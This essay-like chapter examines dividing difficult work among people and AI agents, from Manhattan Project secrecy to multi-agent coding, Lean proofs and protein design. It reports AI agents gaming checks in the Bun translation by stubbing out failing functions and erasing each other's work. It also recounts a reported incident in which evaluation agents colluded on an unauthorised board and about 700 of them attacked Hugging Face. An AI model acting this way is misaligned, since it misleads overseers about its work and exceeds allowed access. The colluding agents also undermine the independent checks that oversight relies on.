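Companies, armies and laboratories have long divided difficult work among people. Some of their projects lasted years and involved thousands of people, so they are much closer in scale to a pivotal act than any of the experiments with language models. But the evidence from them is messier, because nobody runs a large project twice to compare two ways of dividing it.

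### Knowledge that is hard to pass on

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't put into words. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but can't explain how. Cyclists stay upright by steering into a fall, and Polanyi worked out that for a given lean, the sharpness of their turn is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner.

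The innovation economist Eric von Hippel described a broader problem in a 1994 paper on "sticky" information. He defined a piece of information's stickiness as the cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person there can use. Tacit knowledge is sticky, but so are an archive of a million plain facts and a short formula sent to somebody who can't read mathematics.

Von Hippel expected people to solve problems where the sticky information already is. If a problem needs sticky information from two places, the work has to go back and forth between them. When that becomes expensive, people try to divide the problem so that each part needs sticky information from only one place. Simon looked for ways to divide problems into parts that interact weakly, and von Hippel's argument implies that each worker should also already be close to the knowledge their part needs.

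### Groves's rule

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, divided a world-changing task among many people who didn't know what it was. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted everyone to know only what they needed for their own job. In his 1962 memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, he called this the heart of security, because a spy or a careless talker could then give away only a small part of the project. He also thought it made people more efficient by keeping them focused on their own work. His security argument resembles the case for small AI calls, which also assumes that some workers may be disloyal.

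The scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had more freedom to discuss the whole problem. This openness also made spying easier. The physicist Klaus Fuchs worked there on the theory of the bomb and passed what he learned to the Soviet Union.

Even at Los Alamos, many of the supporting staff knew very little. Soldiers with technical training followed written steps and wiring diagrams to operate punched-card machines that calculated how a bomb would behave. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) shows that averaging two numbers took 11 written steps, plus three unwritten ones in which somebody carried the cards from one machine to the next.

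The physicist Richard Feynman took over the group in January 1945. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, Feynman (1976) recalled that the soldiers had solved only three problems in nine months and did not know what their numbers meant. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for Feynman to tell them. They learned that they were helping to build a bomb and that, for example, a higher pressure meant a larger release of energy. According to Feynman, they began working at night without supervision, invented better methods and solved nine problems in the next three months. He believed that telling them the purpose was enough to bring about this change.

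The speed-up is well supported. Archer gives a rate of less than one problem a month before the change, and 12 problems from April to July 1945. The cause is less certain. Much of the gain came from running up to three problems at once, with different coloured cards for each, so that fewer machines stood idle. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, also gives the coloured cards much of the credit, and reports the effect of the briefing only as Feynman's opinion. But the soldiers came up with the coloured cards after the briefing, so the two explanations are compatible. Running three problems at once would account for at most a threefold gain, while Feynman's figures imply a ninefold one.

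The group also had a new manager, replacing Stanley Frankel, who had become so absorbed in experimenting with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone. It had been using faster multiplying machines since November 1944. Archer dates the briefing to about March 1945, and the group finished nothing that month, so neither the new manager nor the new machines had produced the speed-up by then. This favours Feynman's explanation, unless Archer chose March because of the lull.

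The briefing gave the soldiers both a reason to work hard and an understanding of the calculation. Only the understanding matters for AI, because a model doesn't need that kind of motivation, and one of the soldiers' inventions shows how understanding could help. Shortly before the first bomb test, they had about a month to finish an urgent problem, and they normally had to go back and repeat work whenever they found an error. But they noticed that an error on one card first affected only the cards next to it, then spread a little further each time the deck went through the machines. They therefore recalculated only about ten cards around the error. The small deck moved through the machines faster than the main deck of 50, so it could catch up and replace the bad cards. Errors spread this way because neighbouring cards represent neighbouring points in the bomb, so somebody who knows that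 could predict the pattern, while somebody who knows only the wiring diagram would have to discover it by accident.

A second group at Los Alamos did well without being told what the work was for. About 25 people, mostly women, did calculations on desk machines. Mary Frankel, a mathematician married to Stanley, wrote out each calculation as a series of small steps that several people could do at once. Lewis reports that this was faster than one person doing the whole calculation, and produced fewer errors. The group did important calculations twice, and supervisors checked intermediate results. In one test, each person did a single operation, such as multiplying, and passed the result on by index card. They worked as fast as the punched-card machines were expected to.

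These women were in much the same position as the model calls that solved the Towers of Hanoi. Workers don't need to know the purpose of their work when somebody who does has specified every step and arranged good checks. But without knowing the purpose, they are much less able to improve the steps or notice that one of them no longer makes sense.

### The tank of green water

Feynman's other story is about safety. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, large plants were separating uranium-235, the kind that can fuel a bomb, from ordinary uranium. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but the Oak Ridge staff kept getting it wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing, although the Army wanted to keep the laboratory's knowledge at Los Alamos. He saw workers wheeling a tank of green uranium solution and asked whether they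 would handle it the same way once it was purified, and they saw no reason not to.

The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and had concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much purified material. But water slows neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium atoms, so a much smaller quantity in water can start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation. The workers handled the tank without knowing this, and the physicists who could have warned them hadn't seen it.

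When Feynman inspected the plant, he found a further danger. Segrè had noticed a room with many boxes of uranium, but there were more boxes on the other side of the same wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so anyone checking one room at a time could have missed the danger.

The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that they couldn't follow the rules reliably unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility otherwise. The colonel agreed. The staff then set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant so that no single stuck valve could let a dangerous amount build up. When Feynman came back months later, he couldn't read the blueprints, so he pointed at a symbol that he thought might be a valve and asked what would happen if it got stuck. It was a valve,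 and the engineers realised that they had missed a danger. Knowing the physics had let them design their own precautions, but they still needed somebody to check the design.

This account depends mainly on Feynman's memory, in a talk full of comic stories in which he comes out well. He may have embellished the conversations, but other sources support the secrecy and danger he describes. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)*, an Oak Ridge chemist recalls working with uranium that people referred to only by a code name, under threat of imprisonment. According to Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, a research group at another Oak Ridge plant began studying in late 1945 how much uranium the plant's equipment could safely hold.

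If the story is broadly right, it is direct evidence against assuming that a well-checked part is safe. The Army had a safety limit, but it was wrong for uranium in water, and compartmentalisation had separated the people who could have corrected the limit from the people who could see that it mattered.

### Judgement that designers learn from each other

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers for a 1995 article on tacit knowledge. They concluded that documents and computer programs are not enough to design such weapons with confidence. Designers also rely on judgement, which they develop over years of working with experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation passed without this training, some of the ability would disappear and have to be reinvented.

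Designers have some reason to emphasise their own judgement, since it makes them harder to replace. But MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared the histories of different countries' weapons programmes, and found that programmes with information from an earlier one still had to develop the skills themselves. This is a problem for a tree of small calls if the skill develops only through long work on the project itself, because nobody has put the skill into words that could go in a subtask's instructions.

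### Hiding details from other programmers

Software engineers have good evidence that ignorance can be useful. David Parnas gave the classic demonstration in a 1972 paper on dividing programs into modules. His example was a program that takes lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and sorts all the versions alphabetically.

One way to divide this work follows the order of the steps, with separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. But these modules all use the same arrangement of the text in memory, so changing that arrangement means changing nearly all of them. Parnas preferred to have each module hide one design decision from the rest. For example, one module contains all the code that depends on how text is stored, and the others access the text only through it. A change in storage then affects only that module.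 He advised programmers to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to hide each one in its own module.

This supports giving each AI call very little context. It also counts against the most obvious pipeline, in which each worker does one stage. But somebody has to predict which decisions are likely to change, and that requires a good understanding of the whole program.

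Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, at first thought every programmer should see all the details. In the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, he wrote that he had been wrong and Parnas had been right. But he never gave up his belief in conceptual integrity, the principle that a system should follow one consistent set of ideas. He thought those ideas had to come from one mind, or a very few people who agreed with each other.

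Brooks had learned this from a mistake he made on OS/360. A team of ten system architects told him they could write the specifications in ten months, three months more than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers offered to have his team do it on time, and Brooks accepted. The specifications took ten months anyway and were much worse. Brooks estimated that their inconsistencies added a year to debugging. This is one manager's recollection, and nobody knows how the architects would have done. Still, his advice fits with Parnas's. Many people can build a system without knowing each other's details if a few people who understand it have chosen its structure.

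### An aircraft in pieces

Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt found a similar pattern between companies in a 2001 study of aircraft engines. Engine makers bought electronic control systems from specialist suppliers but kept their own experts in the technology. They needed these experts because different parts of an engine improve at different speeds, and a change in one can affect the others in ways that nobody predicted when signing the contract. Brusoni and colleagues concluded that a company which combines other companies' parts has to understand more technologies than it needs for the parts it makes itself.

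Before the 787 airliner, Boeing usually gave its suppliers detailed drawings of the parts it wanted. For the 787, it made its main suppliers responsible for much of the detailed design and expected them to deliver large finished sections ready for quick assembly. L. J. Hart-Smith, a Boeing engineer, had warned in a 2001 company paper that outsourcing could cost more than it saved unless Boeing put enough effort into supporting and coordinating its suppliers.

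The first sections arrived with many parts missing, and some did not fit together properly. In 2009 a test showed that the structure where the wings join the fuselage needed strengthening, which delayed the first flight again. Boeing sent engineers to its suppliers and bought a South Carolina factory that had been making part of the fuselage. The first customer received its aircraft in 2011, more than three years late, and the programme went billions of dollars over budget.

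The division of work wasn't the only cause of the 787's problems. The aircraft used far more carbon fibre than earlier airliners and had a new electrical system, fasteners were in short supply, and Boeing's machinists went on strike for two months in 2008. The 787 eventually succeeded, so the project doesn't show that the design was impossible to divide. But Boeing had to take back some of the work it had given away and learn about problems inside the pieces its plan had left to others.

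### Wentworth's case against general splitting

In 2022 Wentworth argued that cases like these should already have settled the question. He thought anyone who had worked at a technology company with more than a dozen people would know that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. He called his post a rant and said it conveyed his intuitions, not his considered view.

One of Wentworth's examples was a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same thing with product designers and programmers. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he saw no good general solution. In von Hippel's terms, each side has sticky information that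 the other needs.

A critic replied that companies hire more people because larger groups get more done. Wentworth agreed that a hundred people can do more in a month than one person, and that assembly lines and competitive markets divide some problems very well. He asked whether a group can do this when nobody does a large share of the thinking. He also doubted that the size of successful companies proved much, since companies often hire most of their staff after they succeed. Instagram, for example, had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars.

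Some problems divide well, but Wentworth thought that a plan to align AI by decomposition would fail if even one of alignment's many subproblems couldn't be divided. If each subproblem had a 99% chance of dividing well, for example, a project with 100 independent subproblems would have only a 37% chance of avoiding a bad one. This objection is strong against a tree in which every worker must be small, but weaker against Drexler's open agency, which could give a subproblem that doesn't divide well to one very capable system.

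An engineer agreed with Wentworth, drawing on his own experience. He said that on teams of about ten people designing a device, everyone had to constantly explain things to everyone else, until their understanding overlapped heavily. He had often worked on algorithms, lasers, electronics and customers' requirements himself, because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm. He was sure the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

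### Conflicting interests or missing information

Dai made his point that copies of one person lack conflicting interests in reply to this whole argument from human organisations. He drew on economists' models of why companies exist and why markets fail, which depend on people wanting different things. If everyone in those models had the same goal, most of the inefficiency would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical companies exist. Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but thought this difference needed an answer.

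Wentworth's answer was about credit assignment, which means working out how much each piece of work contributed to the result. Economists usually treat this as an incentive problem, because people exaggerate their own contributions. Wentworth thought the lack of information was at least as important. Even people with the same goal need to know which work was valuable and what it cost, and prices are an efficient way to share that information.

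A participant in the discussion described a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic whose residents had spent hours each week negotiating rules about what everyone could do. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Each person could then decide whether an outing was worth the risk to the others without asking them. Even though the residents trusted each other to report their risks honestly, the charge saved them a great deal of negotiation.

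Dai accepted that prices help, but said that people with conflicting interests also distort them, so some useful trades never happen. He added that laborious negotiation might not matter much in a tree with unlimited free labour. Wentworth pointed again to the startups he had worked in, which had such problems even though people weren't competing for credit. He thought that well-meaning people hide contrary evidence, avoid tests that might prove them wrong, and blame other people's work when a prediction fails. These habits could survive in an AI trained to imitate people.

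Rohin Shah argued that AI copies have an advantage because a company has to train every employee in a complicated way of working together, while developers need to train a model only once, however many copies they run. Wentworth agreed, and thought that if proposals relied on this advantage, researchers should make it central and test it. He also expected a small team of copies of himself to do much better than he could alone, though mainly because they would not use many copies.

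### Which problems copies would have

Office politics and low morale should mostly disappear with AI copies, but conflicting interests might remain, because copies given different instructions, or rewarded for different pieces, can work against each other. The pairs of coding agents that failed three-quarters of their tasks had no career interests and often ran on the same model, so removing politics is clearly not enough. Those results support Wentworth's view that missing information causes much of the trouble.

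Every copy of a model immediately has whatever tacit knowledge the model acquired in training, without needing years beside an experienced colleague. But losing tacit knowledge gained during the project would be just as large a problem as it is for human organisations, because anything a copy learns in a call disappears when the call ends, unless the copy writes it down. Developers could train the model again on records of the project, but this would give every later call more of the knowledge they had wanted to keep divided.

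Sticky information should become easier to move because models read so quickly, but only if somebody has recorded it. A written procedure at Oak Ridge would not have mentioned the boxes on the other side of the wall if nobody had thought they mattered.

Almost all the problems with Groves's rule would carry over to AI subtasks, because they come from the decision to withhold information, not from any weakness in the workers. A capable model may also guess the purpose of its subtask from small clues. In that case, developers would lose some of the benefits of an informed worker without getting the secrecy they wanted.

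A good split is easier to find with AI copies than with people. Boeing took years, and had to buy a factory, to change who did what, while developers can redivide work among AI calls in a day. They can also rerun a project with one piece changed to see how much that piece mattered. This works for a program with good tests, but not for an action that people can take only once or for research whose value nobody will know for years.

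## Large software and mathematics projects split among AI agents

Developers have begun to use that freedom on real programs. In early 2026, Anthropic and the code-editor company Cursor each had a group of agents build a large piece of software over a week or two. In May, an engineer used dozens of agents to translate a widely used program into another language. These projects are far larger than the controlled comparisons of one agent with many, but each was done only once, and most of the accounts come from the people who ran them.

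| Project | Code written | Agents at once | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation of Bun | 1,009,272 lines added | About 64 | 11 days | About $165,000 |
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 |
| Web browser | Over a million lines | Hundreds | About a week | Trillions of tokens |

### Translating Bun

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web, and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Forgetting to release memory, or releasing it twice, caused many of Bun's bugs. The Rust language releases memory automatically and rejects many programs that misuse it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move the whole program to Rust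 between 3 and 14 May. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner settled the choices that affected every file before he divided the work. He spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to write each Zig pattern in Rust, and saved the result as a guide. Agents then listed how long each part of every data structure had to stay in memory. The translators worked from the guide and the list.

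About 50 automated workflows did the rest. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448, one file at a time. One agent wrote each translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the change without the author's reasoning and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer noticed that new code released a block of memory that another component was still using and would later release again. The code had compiled and looked plausible. Withholding the author's reasoning may have helped, but the reviewer could find the mistake only because it had learned in training how the other component worked.

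Translating the files took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Nothing worked at that point, and most of the other nine days went to making the pieces fit together. The compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors. Up to 64 agents fixed these in batches, then worked through the failing tests. Bun's existing tests make more than a million checks of what the program does. They don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could run them unchanged on the new version. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner accepted the translation when every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

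Two minutes into the main run, some agents were using commands that set aside or erased other agents' unfinished work, so Sumner forbade those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. Sumner acted as the project's human integrator throughout, spending most of the 11 days watching for problems like these and changing the workflows' instructions.

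The new version had 19 known bugs that the old one didn't. One came from a line of Zig that both checked a value and did necessary work. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program, so the work was left out too. In another case, an agent used a temporary limit of 64 where the original had 2,048, and left a note that a later phase would correct it. No later phase did, and some large projects exceeded the limit. Both mistakes got past two reviewers and the whole test suite. Nineteen bugs in half a million lines is few for ordinary software, and Sumner's team has fixed them all, but a project that has to work the first time would need better checks.

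### A compiler without a coordinator

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude Opus 4.6 and gave the agents no coordinator. Each agent chose what looked like the next obvious job, reserved it with a small text file, merged its work with the other agents' and stopped. A new agent then started with only the code and the progress notes. The finished compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor.

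Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because he found that agents solved the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect. While hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, each agent could work on a different test. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the kernel, because that was one huge job. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

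Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler. He had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files in the second group, and an agent could narrow it down by giving some of those to GCC as well. This let different agents look for different bugs. The method depended on already having a complete, reliable compiler to handle every part that wasn't being tested. Some pairs of files failed only when the new compiler compiled both, so the agents also had to search for those pairs.

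One piece of code needed to start Linux on some processors had to fit in 32 kilobytes, but the new compiler's version took more than 60, so GCC compiles that piece instead. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability. The software developer Simon Willison reported in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, was impressed by the result but took it as evidence that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates the implementation.

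### A browser built by a tree of planners

Cursor's agents built a web browser. The first design described in Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* gave all the agents equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided difficult jobs and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the browser as a whole.

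Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, replaced this with a tree of agents, described in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A root planner was responsible for the entire goal and could hand parts of it to subplanners, which could divide their parts again. Workers at the bottom each did one task without knowing about the larger system, and couldn't talk to each other. When a worker finished, it sent its planner a report with the result and any doubts or unexpected findings. The system ran for a week without human help, and at its peak it saved about 1,000 sets of changes an hour.

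Of the three software projects, this one is most like the trees in the theory, and it suggests that planning can be divided as well as coding. But its pieces were the least thoroughly checked. Cursor first made one agent responsible for checking and merging everyone's work, then removed that role because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. Lin found that requiring every change to be free of errors slowed the system almost to a halt, so he let workers save faulty code and relied on others to fix it soon afterwards.

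The website emsh.cat criticized the project, reporting that the published code produced 34 errors and no working browser. Cursor then added build instructions. Willison followed them and got a browser that displayed pages legibly, though with some badly drawn buttons and a garbled tab name (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Another programmer, annoyed by the publicity, built a 20,000-line browser in three days with a single agent (Willison, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, 2026). Nobody has carefully compared what the two browsers can do, but the smaller one suggests that line count is a poor measure of what Cursor's agents achieved.

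Lin blamed some of the problems on his own instructions. An early version of the browser had a structure that could never have grown into a complete browser. He called this a failure of the initial specification, which hundreds of agents had followed exactly.

### Why formal proofs are easy to share

Mathematics offers a much better way to check the pieces. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in an exact formal language. Mathematicians divide long proofs into smaller results called lemmas. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, anyone can use it after reading only its statement, even if it came from a stranger, an amateur or an AI that nobody trusts. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues have language models write formal proofs to address the models' unreliability.

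Lean also checks how the pieces fit together. An organiser can write the main proof first and put the word "sorry" wherever a lemma still needs a proof. Lean then confirms that the theorem would follow from those lemmas, and keeps track of the gaps while other people fill them. Lean examines every step, so it catches the kind of single false step that can go unnoticed in an obfuscated argument.

People still have to check that the theorem, as formally stated, matches what they meant. If somebody defines "prime number" wrongly, Lean will accept correct proofs about the wrong numbers. But checking the statement and its definitions is a much smaller job than reading the proofs, and it doesn't grow with their length.

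The Equational Theories Project used this method with human volunteers. The mathematician Terence Tao started it in September 2024 to compare 4,694 simple laws about an operation ∘ that combines two things. The volunteers had to find out whether each law implies each of the others, which made 22,028,942 questions. For example, x ∘ y = y ∘ x means that order doesn't matter, and x ∘ (y ∘ z) = (x ∘ y) ∘ z means that grouping doesn't matter. The second law doesn't follow from the first. If ∘ is the average of two numbers, order doesn't matter but grouping does, since 0 ∘ (0 ∘ 4) is 1 and (0 ∘ 0) ∘ 4 is 2.

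Dozens of people took part, and many of them had never worked together. Some wrote programs that settled many easy questions at once, and others worked on the harder ones by hand. Lean checked the contributions, so Tao didn't have to judge who was reliable. The volunteers finished the last formal proof in April 2025, less than seven months after they began.

Every question had an exact meaning before anyone started, and the answers were easy to combine. For instance, if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C without a separate proof. The last few questions, however, needed new mathematical constructions that took people months to find. Lean made it safe to accept ideas from anybody, but it didn't divide the work of coming up with these constructions.

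### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI systems now produce proofs faster than people can read them. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean proofs contained no "sorry", the keyword that stands in for a missing proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, AI generated the mathematical arguments, and staff helped to write them up and formalise them.

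On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they came from about 4,000 problems the company had given an unreleased model. Most results followed one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The problems were largely separate, so the release is better evidence about checking AI work than about splitting a single hard problem.

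Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on that argument. OpenAI revised another 14. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company said an internal audit found the problems. If someone had translated the faulty argument into Lean, Lean would have rejected it before anyone built on it.

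Independent mathematicians have so far examined only a small part of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about those without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

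Anyone can recheck the formalised results by running Lean again, so experts mainly have to judge whether the statements are right, new and interesting. They still have to read the proofs of the other results.

### Specifications that already existed

In the most successful of these projects, people had already put their understanding of the whole into a form a computer could test when the work was divided. Sumner had the old version of Bun and its million checks. Carlini had GCC and good compiler tests, which other programmers had built over decades. Every question in Tao's project was a formal statement. Cursor's agents had copies of the web's written standards, but they couldn't run a written standard to find out that a button was in the wrong place, and their browser was the least reliable result.

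Of the tasks that might end the acute risk period, broad cyber defence comes closest to having such a specification. The Bun translation was a small piece of defensive work, since attackers often exploit the kinds of memory error that Rust prevents. Much of the world's software could be translated in the same way, with the existing program as the reference. But tests mostly record what a program should do, and it is much harder to list everything an attacker must not be able to do. A faithful translation also copies old mistakes. Bun's Rust version inherited a counting error from the Zig code, and a new limit made the error easier to trigger.

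Whole brain emulation has a kind of reference too, because researchers could compare an emulated animal with a living one. They would still have to decide which differences matter, and they couldn't run a million checks in an afternoon. A new kind of molecular machine would have no equivalent of GCC to stand in for the unfinished components while engineers test one of them. Alignment researchers could formalise particular theorems, but nobody has written a formal statement of what it means for an AI to be safe. Finding one is a large part of the problem, so the agents couldn't start with it.

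The workers in these projects were also capable models. When Carlini tried the same compiler project with earlier models, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Lin found that GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, a model trained specifically for coding. The agents could also run programs and read much more of the code than their own piece. These projects therefore support Drexler's open agency, which divides the roles among very capable systems, much more than they support a tree of small, limited calls.

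### Agents that did not stay separate

Sumner's agents interfered with each other by accident, because they shared files. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

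Developers therefore can't assume that calls designed to be separate will stay separate. If calls can communicate, checks that depend on their independence become less reliable, because a majority vote no longer combines separate opinions and a reviewer may be working with the author it is supposed to criticise. If METR is right about the motive, workers may also have a reason to study the automatic checks that a decomposed system relies on.

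The attack is weaker evidence about short calls that can only read and write text, since those have far fewer ways to reach each other. But the agents that translated Bun and wrote the compiler needed tools and shared files. Workers on formal mathematics are easier to isolate, because each can receive a statement and return a proof without access to anything else.

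## Scientists as integrators of narrow AI tools

Protein designers already divide their work among programs that are isolated in much the same way. Each program converts one kind of data into another, with no information about the purpose of the work. Until recently, a scientist always ran the programs and interpreted the results. AI agents have begun to take over that job, so researchers can now see how much of it they can do.

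### Designing a protein in five steps

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body, so designers often want a binder, a small new protein that sticks tightly to a chosen target. A chain of 80 amino acids has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible sequences, far too many to search directly. The usual pipeline breaks the problem into five steps:

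1. **Propose a backbone.** A program such as RFdiffusion receives the shape of the target and a patch on its surface. It returns the path of a new chain that would fit against the patch, without choosing the amino acids.
2. **Fit a sequence.** A second program, such as ProteinMPNN, receives the path and returns sequences of amino acids that are likely to fold into it.
3. **Predict the fold.** A program such as AlphaFold receives a sequence and predicts its shape and how it will attach to the target. The design passes if the prediction matches the backbone from step 1.
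4. **Filter.** The designer ranks the surviving designs by the predictor's confidence, by how likely the protein is to dissolve in water, and by similar scores, and keeps a few dozen.
5. **Test.** A laboratory has cells make each protein and measures whether it binds.

Step 3 is a good check on the earlier steps because it works in the opposite direction, from sequence to shape. But all these programs learned from much the same collection of known proteins, so they can make the same mistakes, and only the laboratory test is independent of the programs.

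The computer checks have no typical pass rate, because designers set their own thresholds and some targets are much easier than others. Better data are available for the later steps. Overath and colleagues (2025) collected 3,766 designs that laboratories had tested against 15 targets, and 11.6% of them bound. Cotet and colleagues (2025) described a public competition to design binders for EGFR, a protein involved in many cancers. In the second round, the organisers tested 400 designs. Cells made 378 of them, but only 53 bound. Many entrants had modified known binders, so these rates may not apply to designs made from scratch.

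In the standard pipeline, people choose the target, the patch of its surface to bind, the thresholds and the number of designs to test. The choice of patch can matter most. When Vázquez Torres and colleagues (2025) designed proteins against cobra toxins, they targeted the part of the toxin that attaches to nerve receptors on muscle. A protein that bound elsewhere on the toxin might have passed every binding check without helping a snakebite victim.

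### An agent runs the pipeline

Running these programs usually takes a specialist days or weeks per target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which two Claude models ran them with almost no help. Staff chose the targets, wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, and supplied research papers and computing time. The models decided where to aim on each target, combined several design programs, and selected 30 designs per target. Staff approved requests for access, kept the computers running, and ordered the designs from two outside companies, which made and tested them.

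Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, and the models succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10–15%, but calculated that from a public database with other targets. In a competition, which gives a closer comparison, 40% of one model's designs bound to a protein called RBX1, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' designs.

That model, Mythos Preview, succeeded with 35.1% of its designs when each session handled a single target, and with 26.7% when one session handled them all. The difference may be due to extra computing rather than to splitting the work, because the separate sessions could use up to 2,500 hours of GPU time per target, compared with roughly 900 in the combined session.

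The failures were unevenly spread. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein was confirmed as a binder. If each design had an independent 27% chance of success, the chance of 90 failures would be less than one in a trillion. Anthropic thinks the protein's smooth surface gives a binder little to hold. Whatever the reason, ordering more designs of the same kind would probably not have helped, just as adding votes from copies of a model doesn't help when they all make the same mistake.

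An AI did take over the integrator's job here, though part of that job was probably done in writing the long prompt. This works because the last step is reliable and failure is harmless. The laboratories could discard 966 useless proteins and keep the rest, so it mattered little that the computer checks were usually wrong.

### Agents that plan the research

Other systems also let AI choose the method or the hypothesis. In the Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues (2025) built at Stanford, one language-model agent acts as the head of a laboratory. It appoints specialist agents and meets with them, and another agent criticises their ideas in these meetings. A researcher asked for nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies and chose three existing programs to score the changes.

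People then made and tested the 92 nanobody designs. More than 90% were soluble, and two bound better to a recent variant while still binding to the original virus. The tests measured binding, not whether the nanobodies protect people. The researcher wrote only about 1% of the words in the project's discussions, but word count is a poor measure of their contribution, because a sentence that chooses the problem can matter more than many pages of discussion.

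Google's AI co-scientist (Gottweis et al., 2025) proposes hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament of debates between AI agents. Scientists set the goal and choose which ideas to test. Some of the drugs it suggested for leukaemia slowed the growth of cancer cells in dishes.

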